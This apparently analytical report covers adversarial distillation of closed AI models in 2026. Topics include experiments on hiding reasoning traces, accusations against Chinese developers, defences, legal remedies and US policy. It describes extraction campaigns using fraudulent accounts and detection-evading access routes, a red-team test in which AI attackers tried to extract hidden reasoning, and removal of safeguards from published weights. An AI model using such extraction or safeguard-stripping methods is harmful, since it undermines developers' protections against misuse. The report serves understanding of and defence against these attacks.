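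Epoch AI adds that distilling into a much smaller model loses a lot, and it would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities. It also mentions tuning to particular benchmarks and the continued need for reinforcement learning.

Outsiders who distil a closed model may also save less. R1's students could learn from its complete reasoning, and OpenAI can use everything its own models produce, but a customer of a closed model usually gets only the final answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning.

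### Full reasoning against summaries

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested how much a student model loses if it sees only summaries of the original model's reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a student trained on complete reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, while a student trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent.

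OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, reports a more detailed experiment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) describes the set-up. The teacher, a GPT-6 Astra-class model, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI fine-tuned one copy of a student model on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and another copy on the exact traces, then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning. It tested both copies before and after that round on two cybersecurity benchmarks, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as the code inside web browsers.

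These are the scores, in percent, when the students could reason at greatest length, about 520,000 tokens:

| Benchmark | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | After fine-tuning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After fine-tuning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 |

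The student trained on full traces did better in every comparison in the table, but it fell behind the student trained on summaries when OpenAI limited both to about 16,000 tokens after reinforcement learning. Under that limit, it scored 13.6 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 18.0 percent for the student trained on summaries. It may have learned to think at length and run out of tokens, though OpenAI's scores alone are not enough to confirm that.

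On SEC-bench Pro, the student trained on summaries was almost useless after fine-tuning but rose to 30.6 percent with a little practice. Testing it only after fine-tuning would have suggested that hiding the reasoning worked almost perfectly. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that a defence can look effective right after distillation and fail once the student has had further reinforcement learning. On ExploitBench, however, practice widened the gap between the students from 6.4 points to 9.8. Hiding the traces evidently makes distillation less effective, but the two benchmarks give different results on whether practice makes up the loss.

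Both companies compared one kind of training data with another. Measuring how much of the 71.8 percent came from Claude would also require the score of the same student model trained on neither. OpenAI is continuing with other students and training procedures, which matters because a student that starts out stronger may need the traces less.

### The 2026 accusations

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this with Claude, through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made its own accusation against one of the three, Moonshot, on 30 September.

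| Accuser | Accused | Scale | Published grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Account data that led to specific researchers |
| Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Account data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Account and infrastructure data, and timing that fitted its product plans |
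| OpenAI | Moonshot | 16,000 prompts over two days, from a campaign lasting most of July | None |

Anthropic gives more detail. It says IP addresses linked the accounts to the companies, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their platforms. All three companies targeted Claude's strongest skills, such as coding and using software tools, though DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning and grading. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If that is right, the owner of a new model has about a day before a determined distiller starts copying it.

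Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its reading of them, but its claims are specific enough for the companies to deny in detail. OpenAI offered less support for its claims. In *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, a report for the security news site CyberScoop, Johnson (2026) noted that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for its attribution. OpenAI had linked people working on behalf of Moonshot to a "core cluster" of the activity, but was not sure that all the activity was connected. It told Johnson it would not share more "for security reasons". OpenAI first saw the activity on 1 July, and counted 4,000 users on the two busiest days, 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when it says it stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI did not say how many of the 16,000 prompts succeeded.

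OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models, Just Security reports. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million interactions over six weeks, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic called it the "largest known distillation attack" against its models (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA jointly warned about six Chinese companies.

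The companies have said little in public about the specific claims. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's questions in July, when US officials were accusing it over its new model, Kimi K3. DeepSeek's earlier denial concerned R1 and OpenAI's reasoning examples, not Claude. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the US agencies on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai also calls distillation widely accepted.

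Anthropic agrees that distillation is a normal and legitimate method. It objects to the use of fraudulent accounts and to breaches of its contract terms and its ban on sales to China. The ministry's general defence of distillation does not address these objections.

### Does distillation explain Chinese progress?

Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of the Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from US models. Its evidence covers traffic to Claude but not the developers' training runs, and only those could show how much Claude's answers improved their models.

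According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and how much computing it has for training. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange. If the other companies' exchanges were equally long, Moonshot would have collected about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek a little over one billion, less than a third of what it takes to distil R1 into smaller models. The lengths surely varied, and an exchange in which Claude grades an answer could be very short. Still, the amounts differ so much that a single verdict on "Chinese distillation" makes little sense.

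Lambert doubted that DeepSeek's few samples made much difference, but Lambert and Epoch AI both think that as much data as MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. Epoch AI calls distillation the most compelling explanation it has found for how developers with little computing power might keep up, but it still thinks computing power matters most.

Other researchers are more sceptical. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several pointed to the lack of evidence for the distillation claims, and some to the model's technical innovations. They had a strong case about K3, since proof that a company once queried Claude does not show that the answers made a particular model good. But the innovations do not rule out distillation, because a developer can invent new methods and also distil.

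It is hard to tell how much closed models contributed to a finished model, partly because some of their contribution is indirect, as with the PDF converter that Interconnects describes. Only the accused companies could train with and without the disputed data, and they have no reason to pay for that or publish the result.

### Defences and their costs

Closed developers try to stop distillers from opening accounts, and to give those who do get in less useful material.

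Account bans are the bluntest defence against distillation. OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), and the pace rose considerably over the summer. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands, some of them less than two hours after the attack began. Bans alone don't achieve much, because new accounts replaced within hours the ones Anthropic banned, and one reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. OpenAI now requires firms that resell direct access to its models to apply for approval first. The companies also tell one another what to look for, since a distiller banned by one can move to another.

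They protect the reasoning in several ways at once. OpenAI hides it behind summaries, trains its models to refuse requests for it, and has separate classifiers check both the request and the reply. To test these measures, OpenAI had six AI models play the attacker. They adapted to the target's replies but saw only what an outside user could see. The average success rate fell between GPT-6 Astra, as OpenAI first protected it in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra in November:

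| What the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If real attackers did as well as the test models, 16,000 attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests would have produced about 8,600 traces in September and about 32 in November. The newer model also has newer safeguards, so the comparison does not show how much the model and the safeguards each contributed. OpenAI has begun to add some of the improvements to the older model. The test attackers may also be less inventive than a well-funded company with months to try, though a fall this large probably reflects a real improvement.

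Anthropic reported similar progress a month earlier in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). It estimates that distillers now harvest around 90 to 99 percent less data, but calls the evidence early.

Measures against this copying also affect paying customers. Programs that edit earlier parts of a conversation can lose the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models. The model then has to reason again, which takes time and money and can make the answer worse. Anthropic says it wrongly blocks less than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests, so a company that sends a million a day could lose up to a thousand of them. Anthropic also charges for blocked requests. OpenAI's November document doesn't give its own error rate.

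Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, whose traffic amounted to trillions of tokens. It admits that doing nothing would be easier for a company, because distillers are customers too. If some other companies do nothing, distillers will move to their models, and Anthropic's defences will protect only Claude.

None of this protects the final answers, which a developer has to hand over to sell the model. Anthropic's student model reached 71.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified with only summaries of the reasoning, so a distiller who gets no traces can still have useful training material. One response is to change what the customer receives. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) studies ways of rewording reasoning traces to make them worse training material or to embed a mark that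 the owner can verify later. The US agencies similarly recommend altering replies when a provider suspects distillation. A mark might also supply the evidence that OpenAI's accusation lacked.

### Do the safeguards carry over?

The companies also warn that a student may acquire the teacher's skills but not its safeguards. In February, Anthropic wrote that distilled models were unlikely to keep its protections, but gave no measurements. In October, it said that developers have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities. As an example, it accused Zhipu of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading US models. The October claim is about what developers chose to release, so it does not settle whether safeguards are lost in distillation itself.

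Many of a closed model's protections would probably be missing from a student model trained on its outputs. The classifiers that check requests and replies run on the owner's computers, so the student cannot copy them from the text. Other protections are part of the closed model's own behaviour, mostly as refusals. These enter the training data only if the student's developer sends harmful requests and keeps the replies, which a developer collecting examples of good programming has no need to do.

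OpenAI's experiment supports part of this. Its teacher did only programming and defensive work, yet the student trained on its full traces became better at exploiting browser flaws. OpenAI concluded that enough traces of permitted work can teach skills that go beyond that work. A teacher that refused every request for an attack would still have passed on those skills. For direct evidence about refusals, researchers could send the same harmful requests to the teacher, the student and a copy of the student not trained on the teacher's outputs, and compare how often each refused.

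Student models sometimes inherit more than their developers intended. The security company Penligent describes experiments in which hidden traits passed from teacher to student through numbers, code and reasoning traces. Whether a trait passes seems to depend heavily on how closely the two models are related and how the developer trains the student. A rival's student may have little in common with Claude, so these experiments offer only weak reassurance here.

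Developers also choose which behaviour to keep. By Anthropic's account, DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions, such as ones about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer away from such topics. A developer could use the same approach to give its model good safeguards against misuse. But if the developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can remove those safeguards with further training.

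## What can the owner of a closed system enforce against a rebuild?

Hiding reasoning traces and banning accounts make distillation harder but do not stop a developer who never queries the closed model. Owners can also sue or ask a government for help. Oracle, which took over Sun's rights in Java, sued Google for copyright and patent infringement and lost on both, in a case that lasted almost eleven years. Owners of closed AI models have weaker copyright claims than Oracle had. Their better claims depend on how the rebuilder obtained its material, so they help somewhat against distillation but very little against a clean rebuild.

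### Oracle's copyright claim

When the case first came to trial in 2012, the dispute was about the declaring lines and the way those lines arranged 37 packages.

The judge told the jury to assume that copyright covered the arrangement, and left himself to decide whether it did. The US District Court for the Northern District of California explained in its order that an appeals court that disagreed with him could then reinstate the jury's verdict without an expensive retrial. The plan failed because the jurors found that Google had infringed but deadlocked on fair use, a defence in US law that allows some copying without the owner's permission.

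The judge then ruled for Google. He reasoned that Java's rules allow only one way to write each declaring line, and that nobody can own the only way of expressing something. Copyright does not protect names and short phrases either. The arrangement of the methods was a harder question, because Google could have sorted them into different classes and packages, and he accepted that Sun's version was creative. But each full name, in the form `java.package.Class.method()`, is also a command that makes the computer do a particular job. He therefore held that the whole structure was a "system or method of operation", which section 102(b) of the Copyright Act leaves unprotected.

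Oracle's appeal went to the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, because the suit had originally included patent claims. Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Fair Use in Google-Oracle Software Battle* describes what followed. In 2014 the Federal Circuit reversed the judge, holding that section 102(b) does not automatically exclude the functional parts of a program. It sent the question of fair use back for a second trial, and in 2016 a new jury sided with Google. In 2018 the Federal Circuit reversed that result too, which exposed Google to an award of several billion dollars. The Supreme Court had declined to hear Google's appeal in 2015 but took the case this time, and in April 2021 it ruled for Google by six votes to two.

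### Four factors, two opposite answers

US copyright law lists four factors that courts weigh when deciding whether a use is fair. The two appeals rulings disagreed on three of them. A use is "transformative" if it adds something with a new purpose rather than merely supplying the original again.

| Factor | Federal Circuit, 2018 | Supreme Court, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | No reasonable jury could find it transformative | Transformative, because it served a new smartphone platform |
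| Nature of the copied work | Left the jury's implied finding for Google alone | Favoured Google, because much of the lines' value came from programmers who had learned them |
| Amount copied | No reasonable jury could find it insignificant | About 0.4 percent of the program, tied to the new purpose |
| Effect on the owner's market | No reasonable jury could find no harm | Android was no substitute for Java SE, and enforcing the copyright could harm the public |

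The second factor explains much of the outcome. The command `java.lang.Math.max`, which finds the larger of two numbers, is useful to a programmer mainly because she has already put in the effort to learn it. Ochoa compares this to the QWERTY keyboard, which is valuable because everyone uses the same layout. He also quotes a judge in an earlier dispute over spreadsheet menus, who saw no reason why users should stay captive to one company because of what they themselves had learned.

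As evidence of market harm, Oracle could point to Android's $42 billion in revenue by 2015. But neither Sun nor Oracle had built a successful smartphone platform with Java, so it was hard to show that they would have earned that money without Android.

Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Alito, dissented. The Copyright Act defines a program as instructions that a computer uses "directly or indirectly", and Thomas read "indirectly" as covering declaring code. Ochoa finds this unconvincing because all human-readable code works indirectly. Another program has to translate it before the computer can run it. The dissenters also took the harm to Oracle's market more seriously than the majority did, including the discount Amazon won by threatening to use Android.

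Thomas's stronger complaint was that the majority skipped the question of whether copyright covers declaring code. The majority only assumed that it can, so the Court neither endorsed nor overturned the Federal Circuit's 2014 ruling. Thomas thought this took the questions in the wrong order and made it hard to imagine when declaring code would ever keep its protection. Ochoa, who signed a brief supporting Google, agrees with him about the effect but welcomes it. He suspects that Justice Breyer, who wrote the majority opinion, wanted to deny protection outright but could not find five votes.

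Google therefore won because the law excused its copying, and the court did not approve its procedures. Writing its own implementing code did help, because it kept 97 percent of the code in the 37 packages out of the dispute. Ochoa also thinks that employing 100 programmers for more than three years fits badly with Oracle's portrayal of Google as a pirate. But even if Google had run a perfect clean room, Oracle could have brought the same suit over the same declaring lines.

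### Did asking for a licence count against Google?

Trial lawyers would generally call it a bad fact when a company asks for a licence, fails to get one and goes ahead anyway, because the company seems to be admitting that it needed one.

In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court held that being refused permission does not weigh against fair use, because someone may ask simply to avoid a lawsuit. The rap group 2 Live Crew had asked to use the song "Pretty Woman" and been refused. In Google's case, the majority added that much of what Sun was selling was the Java name and Sun's cooperation, and Google went without both.

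So a developer loses little by asking for a licence, and the same should hold for an AI company that asks a closed developer for permission to distil its model. A developer can lose more by accepting the terms. Apache asked for the test kit but never accepted its terms, whereas anyone who opens an account with Anthropic or OpenAI has accepted that company's terms.

### Who owns a model's weights and answers?

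An AI developer could repeat Oracle's strategy only if it owned the copyright in something the rebuilder had copied. The request format is the closest thing to declaring code, but Ochoa notes that most courts do not protect the specifications that one program must follow to work with another. He cites rulings that let rivals take apart Sega's and Sony's console software to learn how to make compatible products. vLLM's developers, who copied OpenAI's format so that customers' programs would keep working, look similarly safe.

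The case for copyright in model weights is weak for a different reason. US copyright requires a human author, as an appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a computer-generated picture. Engineers choose the training data and the settings, but a calculation produces the weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright largely does not cover weights or outputs. Even if a court ruled that it covers weights, the ruling would mostly help the owner against someone who had stolen or leaked them, since a distiller trains its own weights.

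The model's answers raise the same problem of authorship, and the closed developers have in any case given up their claim to them. OpenAI's terms assign any rights it has in the output to the customer, and Anthropic's commercial terms also leave ownership with the customer. A developer that has given up these rights has little basis to sue the customer for copying the output.

AI companies would also find it awkward to win a copyright claim against a distiller, because they defend their own training on other people's books and articles as fair use. In 2025 William Alsup, the judge in both Java trials, accepted that defence for books that Anthropic had bought. If Claude's answers were protected by copyright, a distiller would cite that ruling against Anthropic. The distiller's defence could still fail, because the Supreme Court relied on Android being no substitute for Java SE, while a model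 distilled from Claude may compete with Claude for the same customers.

### Patents

Oracle's patent claims failed sooner. The jury heard them in a separate phase of the 2012 trial and found no infringement, and Oracle did not appeal that verdict.

In theory, patents are the best protection against a clean rebuild, because independent invention is no defence to infringement, but they suit closed AI poorly. Google holds a US patent on the transformer, but competitors still build their models on transformers. A patent applicant has to publish the invention, which a developer with a secret training method wants to avoid. US courts also refuse patents on abstract ideas, including mathematics, and much of a training method is mathematics. A US patent generally does not reach training that takes place in China.

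### Contract terms and strangers

Sun's field-of-use limit and the AI developers' ban on training competitors affect different stages of a rebuild. Apache could turn down Sun's test kit and still write all of Harmony, whereas a developer who turns down OpenAI's terms gets no outputs and so cannot distil OpenAI's models directly, though it can still train a model of its own.

The terms are hardest to enforce against people who never agreed to them. A copyright or patent binds everybody, while a contract generally binds only its parties. Suppose a customer breaks the terms by collecting a million answers from Claude and posting them online, and a second company trains on them. Anthropic can sue the customer for breach, but the second company never agreed to the terms. The same problem arises on a larger scale when a distiller publishes its weights, because other Chinese developers can then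 distil freely from that model, as CNAS points out.

The breach can also be hard to find. CNAS describes how a customer can use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, which sends the requests to Amazon. Amazon promises not to share customers' inputs or outputs with the companies that made the models, so Anthropic may see little or nothing. Other services pass many customers' requests to many models through a single connection.

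Enforcement is harder still against Chinese firms. Anthropic does not sell to them, so the accounts it traced to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were registered to others. Anthropic would have to prove who was behind each account and then collect damages from a company with few assets in the United States.

Even a customer who plainly accepted the terms can argue that copyright law overrides a contract that limits copying. US courts disagree about when it does. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence that barred commercial use of telephone listings, although copyright did not protect the listings themselves. That helps OpenAI, whose outputs are in much the same position. But in 2024 Alsup dismissed claims by the social network X against a company that scraped and sold its users' public posts, holding that X was trying to build a private copyright system. Henderson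 and Lemley expect terms against competition to fare worse in court than terms against harmful uses. They note that developers had closed accounts to enforce their terms but had not sued for damages.

The terms therefore work best as grounds for closing an account, which the developer can do immediately and without going to court. They also deter companies with a reputation and assets in the United States, but closed developers complain most about other companies.

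### Trade secrets and deception

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Unpublished training methods and weights fit this definition well. But the law protects the owner only against improper ways of learning the secret, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly allows independent derivation and reverse engineering. The law reserves exclusive rights for inventors who publish their inventions, because they give the public something in return.

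A clean rebuild is hard to attack because trade secret law allows independent discovery. If DeepSeek worked out for itself how to train a model to reason, OpenAI has no claim, even if the two methods are identical. But an engineer who carries a method from one developer to the next can be liable, because he owed his first employer a duty of secrecy.

Deception also helps the owner, because the Act lists misrepresentation among the improper means. The operators of 24,000 fraudulent accounts presumably misrepresented who they were. It is less clear that they obtained a secret, since Anthropic sells Claude's answers to any eligible customer and a single answer is hardly confidential. A case about insurance prices, *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), gives owners some support. Anyone could look up a quote on the company's public website, but an appeals court held that using a program to harvest quotes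 in enormous numbers could still count as taking the secret database behind them. Developers have a stronger claim over hidden reasoning traces than over ordinary answers, because they work hard to conceal the traces. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) still treats the status of systematically extracted outputs as a novel legal question.

The same article suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, may apply more directly, because the distillers used false credentials to get past access restrictions. The false credentials matter because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a person who may use a system does not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Under that ruling, a registered customer who quietly trains a competing model probably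 does not violate the Act, but a banned company that returns under an invented name may.

Prosecutors would still struggle to bring anyone in China to trial. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) concludes that the computer-fraud and trade-secret statutes are probably not enough against state-backed extraction on an industrial scale.

### Eleven years is too long

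Oracle sued in August 2010 and lost in April 2021, ten years and eight months later. If OpenAI had sued when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, a case of that length would end in October 2029. The students' full-size rebuild of GPT-2 took at most nine months.

Future cases might move faster than Oracle's, which went through two juries and two full appeals before the pandemic delayed it by several months. Ochoa expects fewer such disputes to reach trial because the Supreme Court held that fair use is ultimately a question for judges. A court can also order a defendant to stop while the case continues.

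Such an order has limited value once the weights are public, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Damages are a poor substitute, because a developer that gives its model away may never earn enough to pay them. Google, by contrast, could have paid a multi-billion-dollar judgment out of Android's revenue.

### What Washington had done by December 2026

Developers of closed models have turned to the US government partly because private remedies are slow. By early December 2026, officials had made many accusations and proposals but imposed few penalties. None of the measures below was a penalty for distillation.

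| Date in 2026 | Measure | Effect by early December |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | House committee approves H.R. 8283, a bill to list and punish distillers | Apparently not law |
| 23 April | White House memo NSTM-4 | Commits officials to share information and consider penalties |
| 24 April | State Department warnings about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Diplomatic pressure only |
| June | Report that officials have held back the blacklisting of DeepSeek and over 100 other firms | No listing |
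| September | Joint warning from the NSA, FBI and CISA | Advice to industry |
| October | AI Cyber Defense Act proposed | Voluntary standards, if passed |
| November | Commerce Department blacklists Megaspeed and six other firms | In force, over the risk of chip diversion |

The most ambitious proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, which Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. It covers attacks on closed models that Americans own. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains the procedure:

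1. Within 180 days, the executive branch would identify the foreign companies that had extracted capabilities from US models, and the networks that supplied them with fraudulent accounts.
2. The government would publish the names on an AI Model Extraction Attackers List and report to Congress, with yearly updates for three years.
3. A committee of officials from several departments would vote on whether to add each company to the Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to send controlled goods to a company on that list, and the government usually refuses.
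4. The president could also freeze the company's property under emergency economic powers, but would not have to.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously. Huizenga then offered the same text as an amendment to a larger package (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The package was probably the annual defence bill, to which supporters had hoped to attach the text. In a student opinion piece, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill and the government to blacklist the Chinese developers on 15 November, so neither seems to have happened by then.

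Officials could have acted without a new law. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department needs only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to put a company on the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had already approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026) reports that a spokesman for China's foreign ministry objected to the list in general, and that experts quoted by the state newspaper called the delay a good sign for relations.

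The October bill is much milder. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open-weight developers, which no US agency has yet done precisely.

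Closed developers could catch more distillers if they exchanged account details and attack patterns as they found them, but their lawyers worry that antitrust authorities might object to rivals sharing information. Just Security recommends that regulators issue a joint statement like their 2014 one on cybersecurity, followed by explicit legal protection for such sharing.

### The case for penalties

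Supporters mainly argue that distillers risk almost nothing and could gain a lot, because one who loses an account opens another within hours. Technical defences slow the work but don't change that incentive. Pat Harrigan, a Republican sponsor of the October bill, told Johnson that Chinese developers can follow six to twelve months behind American ones for 5 to 10 percent of the spending, then overtake them if the US market falters. His percentage is a politician's estimate, and Epoch AI's measurements suggest a much smaller saving across a broad set of abilities.

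The security argument for H.R. 8283 is partly that distillation weakens export controls on chips. The United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 percent, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, and the controls are meant to preserve that lead. Because distillation makes up for some of a developer's missing computing power, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, describes the bill as closing a loophole in the controls. Supporters also say that the results of distillation reach China's armed forces. CNAS reports that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system built on DeepSeek.

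George Whitesides, the October bill's Democratic sponsor, makes the narrower claim that each month of delay gives more time to build safeguards. This is the most persuasive of these arguments because it doesn't depend on penalties stopping distillation permanently.

### The case against, or for a narrower law

Most of the criticism concerns how officials would decide who is guilty. Maldonado, who supports H.R. 8283 in principle, objects that its definition of an attack relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. Companies write those terms, change them often and use them to forbid much harmless conduct. She would punish only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

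She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each name on the list, since the designations would probably rest on what the AI companies had reported. That concern is realistic. In July Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to build Kimi K3 and of running an internal platform that switched between access routes to avoid detection. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, notes that he didn't explain how the government knew. Just Security considers the bill's required assessment a partial answer, because it would have to report what part distillation played in each developer's work, which no public record yet shows.

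Penalties would also create problems for the United States. American cloud companies would have to screen their customers more closely, and firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models might not know whether they could still use them. China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, which the United States has little capacity to refine. Companies can also get around penalties. Just Security cites research showing that blacklisted Chinese technology companies have set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces, but it has still published GLM-5.

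Critics also consider the complaint hypocritical, because American developers trained their models on text from the open internet, mostly without asking or paying the authors. Johnson points to the lawsuits over this. The comparison is a strong objection to companies that describe all copying of their outputs as theft. It is weaker against a law aimed at false identities and ban evasion, since an author whose article was on a public web page had no identity checks or bans to evade.

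### Should American open-weight developers be allowed to distil?

Terms against training competitors most restrict small American developers, which Congress says it wants to help. A small American company that distils Claude and publishes the weights is easier to find and sue than a Chinese company that does the same. American businesses that want a strong open model may then choose a Chinese one. House committees are already investigating how Chinese models came to be used in American products.

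Maldonado asks for explicit safe harbours for open-source development, academic research and security testing. These would protect an American developer from sanctions, but Anthropic and OpenAI could still enforce their contracts. Permission to distil would still require the closed developers' consent or a law that overrode their terms.

There is a fair case for such a law, since distillation is a standard technique and the law would put American open-weight developers on a more equal footing with Chinese ones. But once the weights are public, anybody, including the companies the sanctions are meant to stop, can distil the distilled model without breaking anyone's terms. The closed developer would also lose out without having any say. A negotiated licence seems more workable. OpenAI already gives business customers tools for distilling its models into versions of their own, and it could offer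 open-weight developers something similar for older models or particular skills.

### Chips and the clean rebuild

None of the bills on distillation would apply to a developer that reads published papers, collects public data and trains its own model. A Chinese company that rebuilt Claude Mythos this way would not belong on the Attackers List, even if the resulting model were dangerous.

Chip controls do affect such a company, because it has to do all the computing itself. In November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department did not state in the rule that any diversion took place. Chip controls are a blunt way to protect a withheld capability,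 since they slow harmless training as much as dangerous training and apply only to the countries they name. But they are the only US measure discussed here that makes a clean rebuild more expensive.

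## How long do withheld capabilities stay out of open-weight models?

Chip controls, account bans and hidden reasoning traces slow a rebuild without preventing it, so they only give the owner more time. Researchers measure that time as the lag between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Most of the recent figures fall between two and seven months. Part of the spread comes from differences in how researchers measure the lag, and nearly all the figures describe closed models that were already on sale.

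### Sixty-four days or ninety-three?

The simplest method, used by Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, is to take the day a developer published a model's weights and find the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. Its *AI Trends* describes its Progress Index as an item response theory estimate. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so that models can share one scale even if they took different tests.

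Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached when it went on sale on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no stronger open-weight model had come out.

The first number shows how quickly Moonshot followed Anthropic. The second shows how far out of date a person who could use only open weights was on 3 December. Lags at launch flatter open-weight developers a little, because they catch each one on its best day. Raschka gives these:

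| Open-weight model | Days behind at launch |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

### One set of scores, several answers

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It compares models using its own index, the ECI, which combines many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and counts back to the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average includes days when open-weight models were not improving.

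The measured lag depends heavily on what counts as catching up. To allow for chance in the scores, Epoch AI repeatedly recalculates its index from random samples of its benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open-weight model needed the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025. Under the stricter rule, K2.6 was at least five months behind when it was released.

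Converting the gap in points into time gives an even longer lag. Open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI finds that the best closed models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points takes about seven months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, also differ by roughly 8 points. Four months is therefore the shortest lag these scores support.

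### Particular skills

Developers that withhold a capability are usually withholding a particular skill, which since 2026 has mostly been hacking. Open-weight models are further behind in hacking than their average lag suggests.

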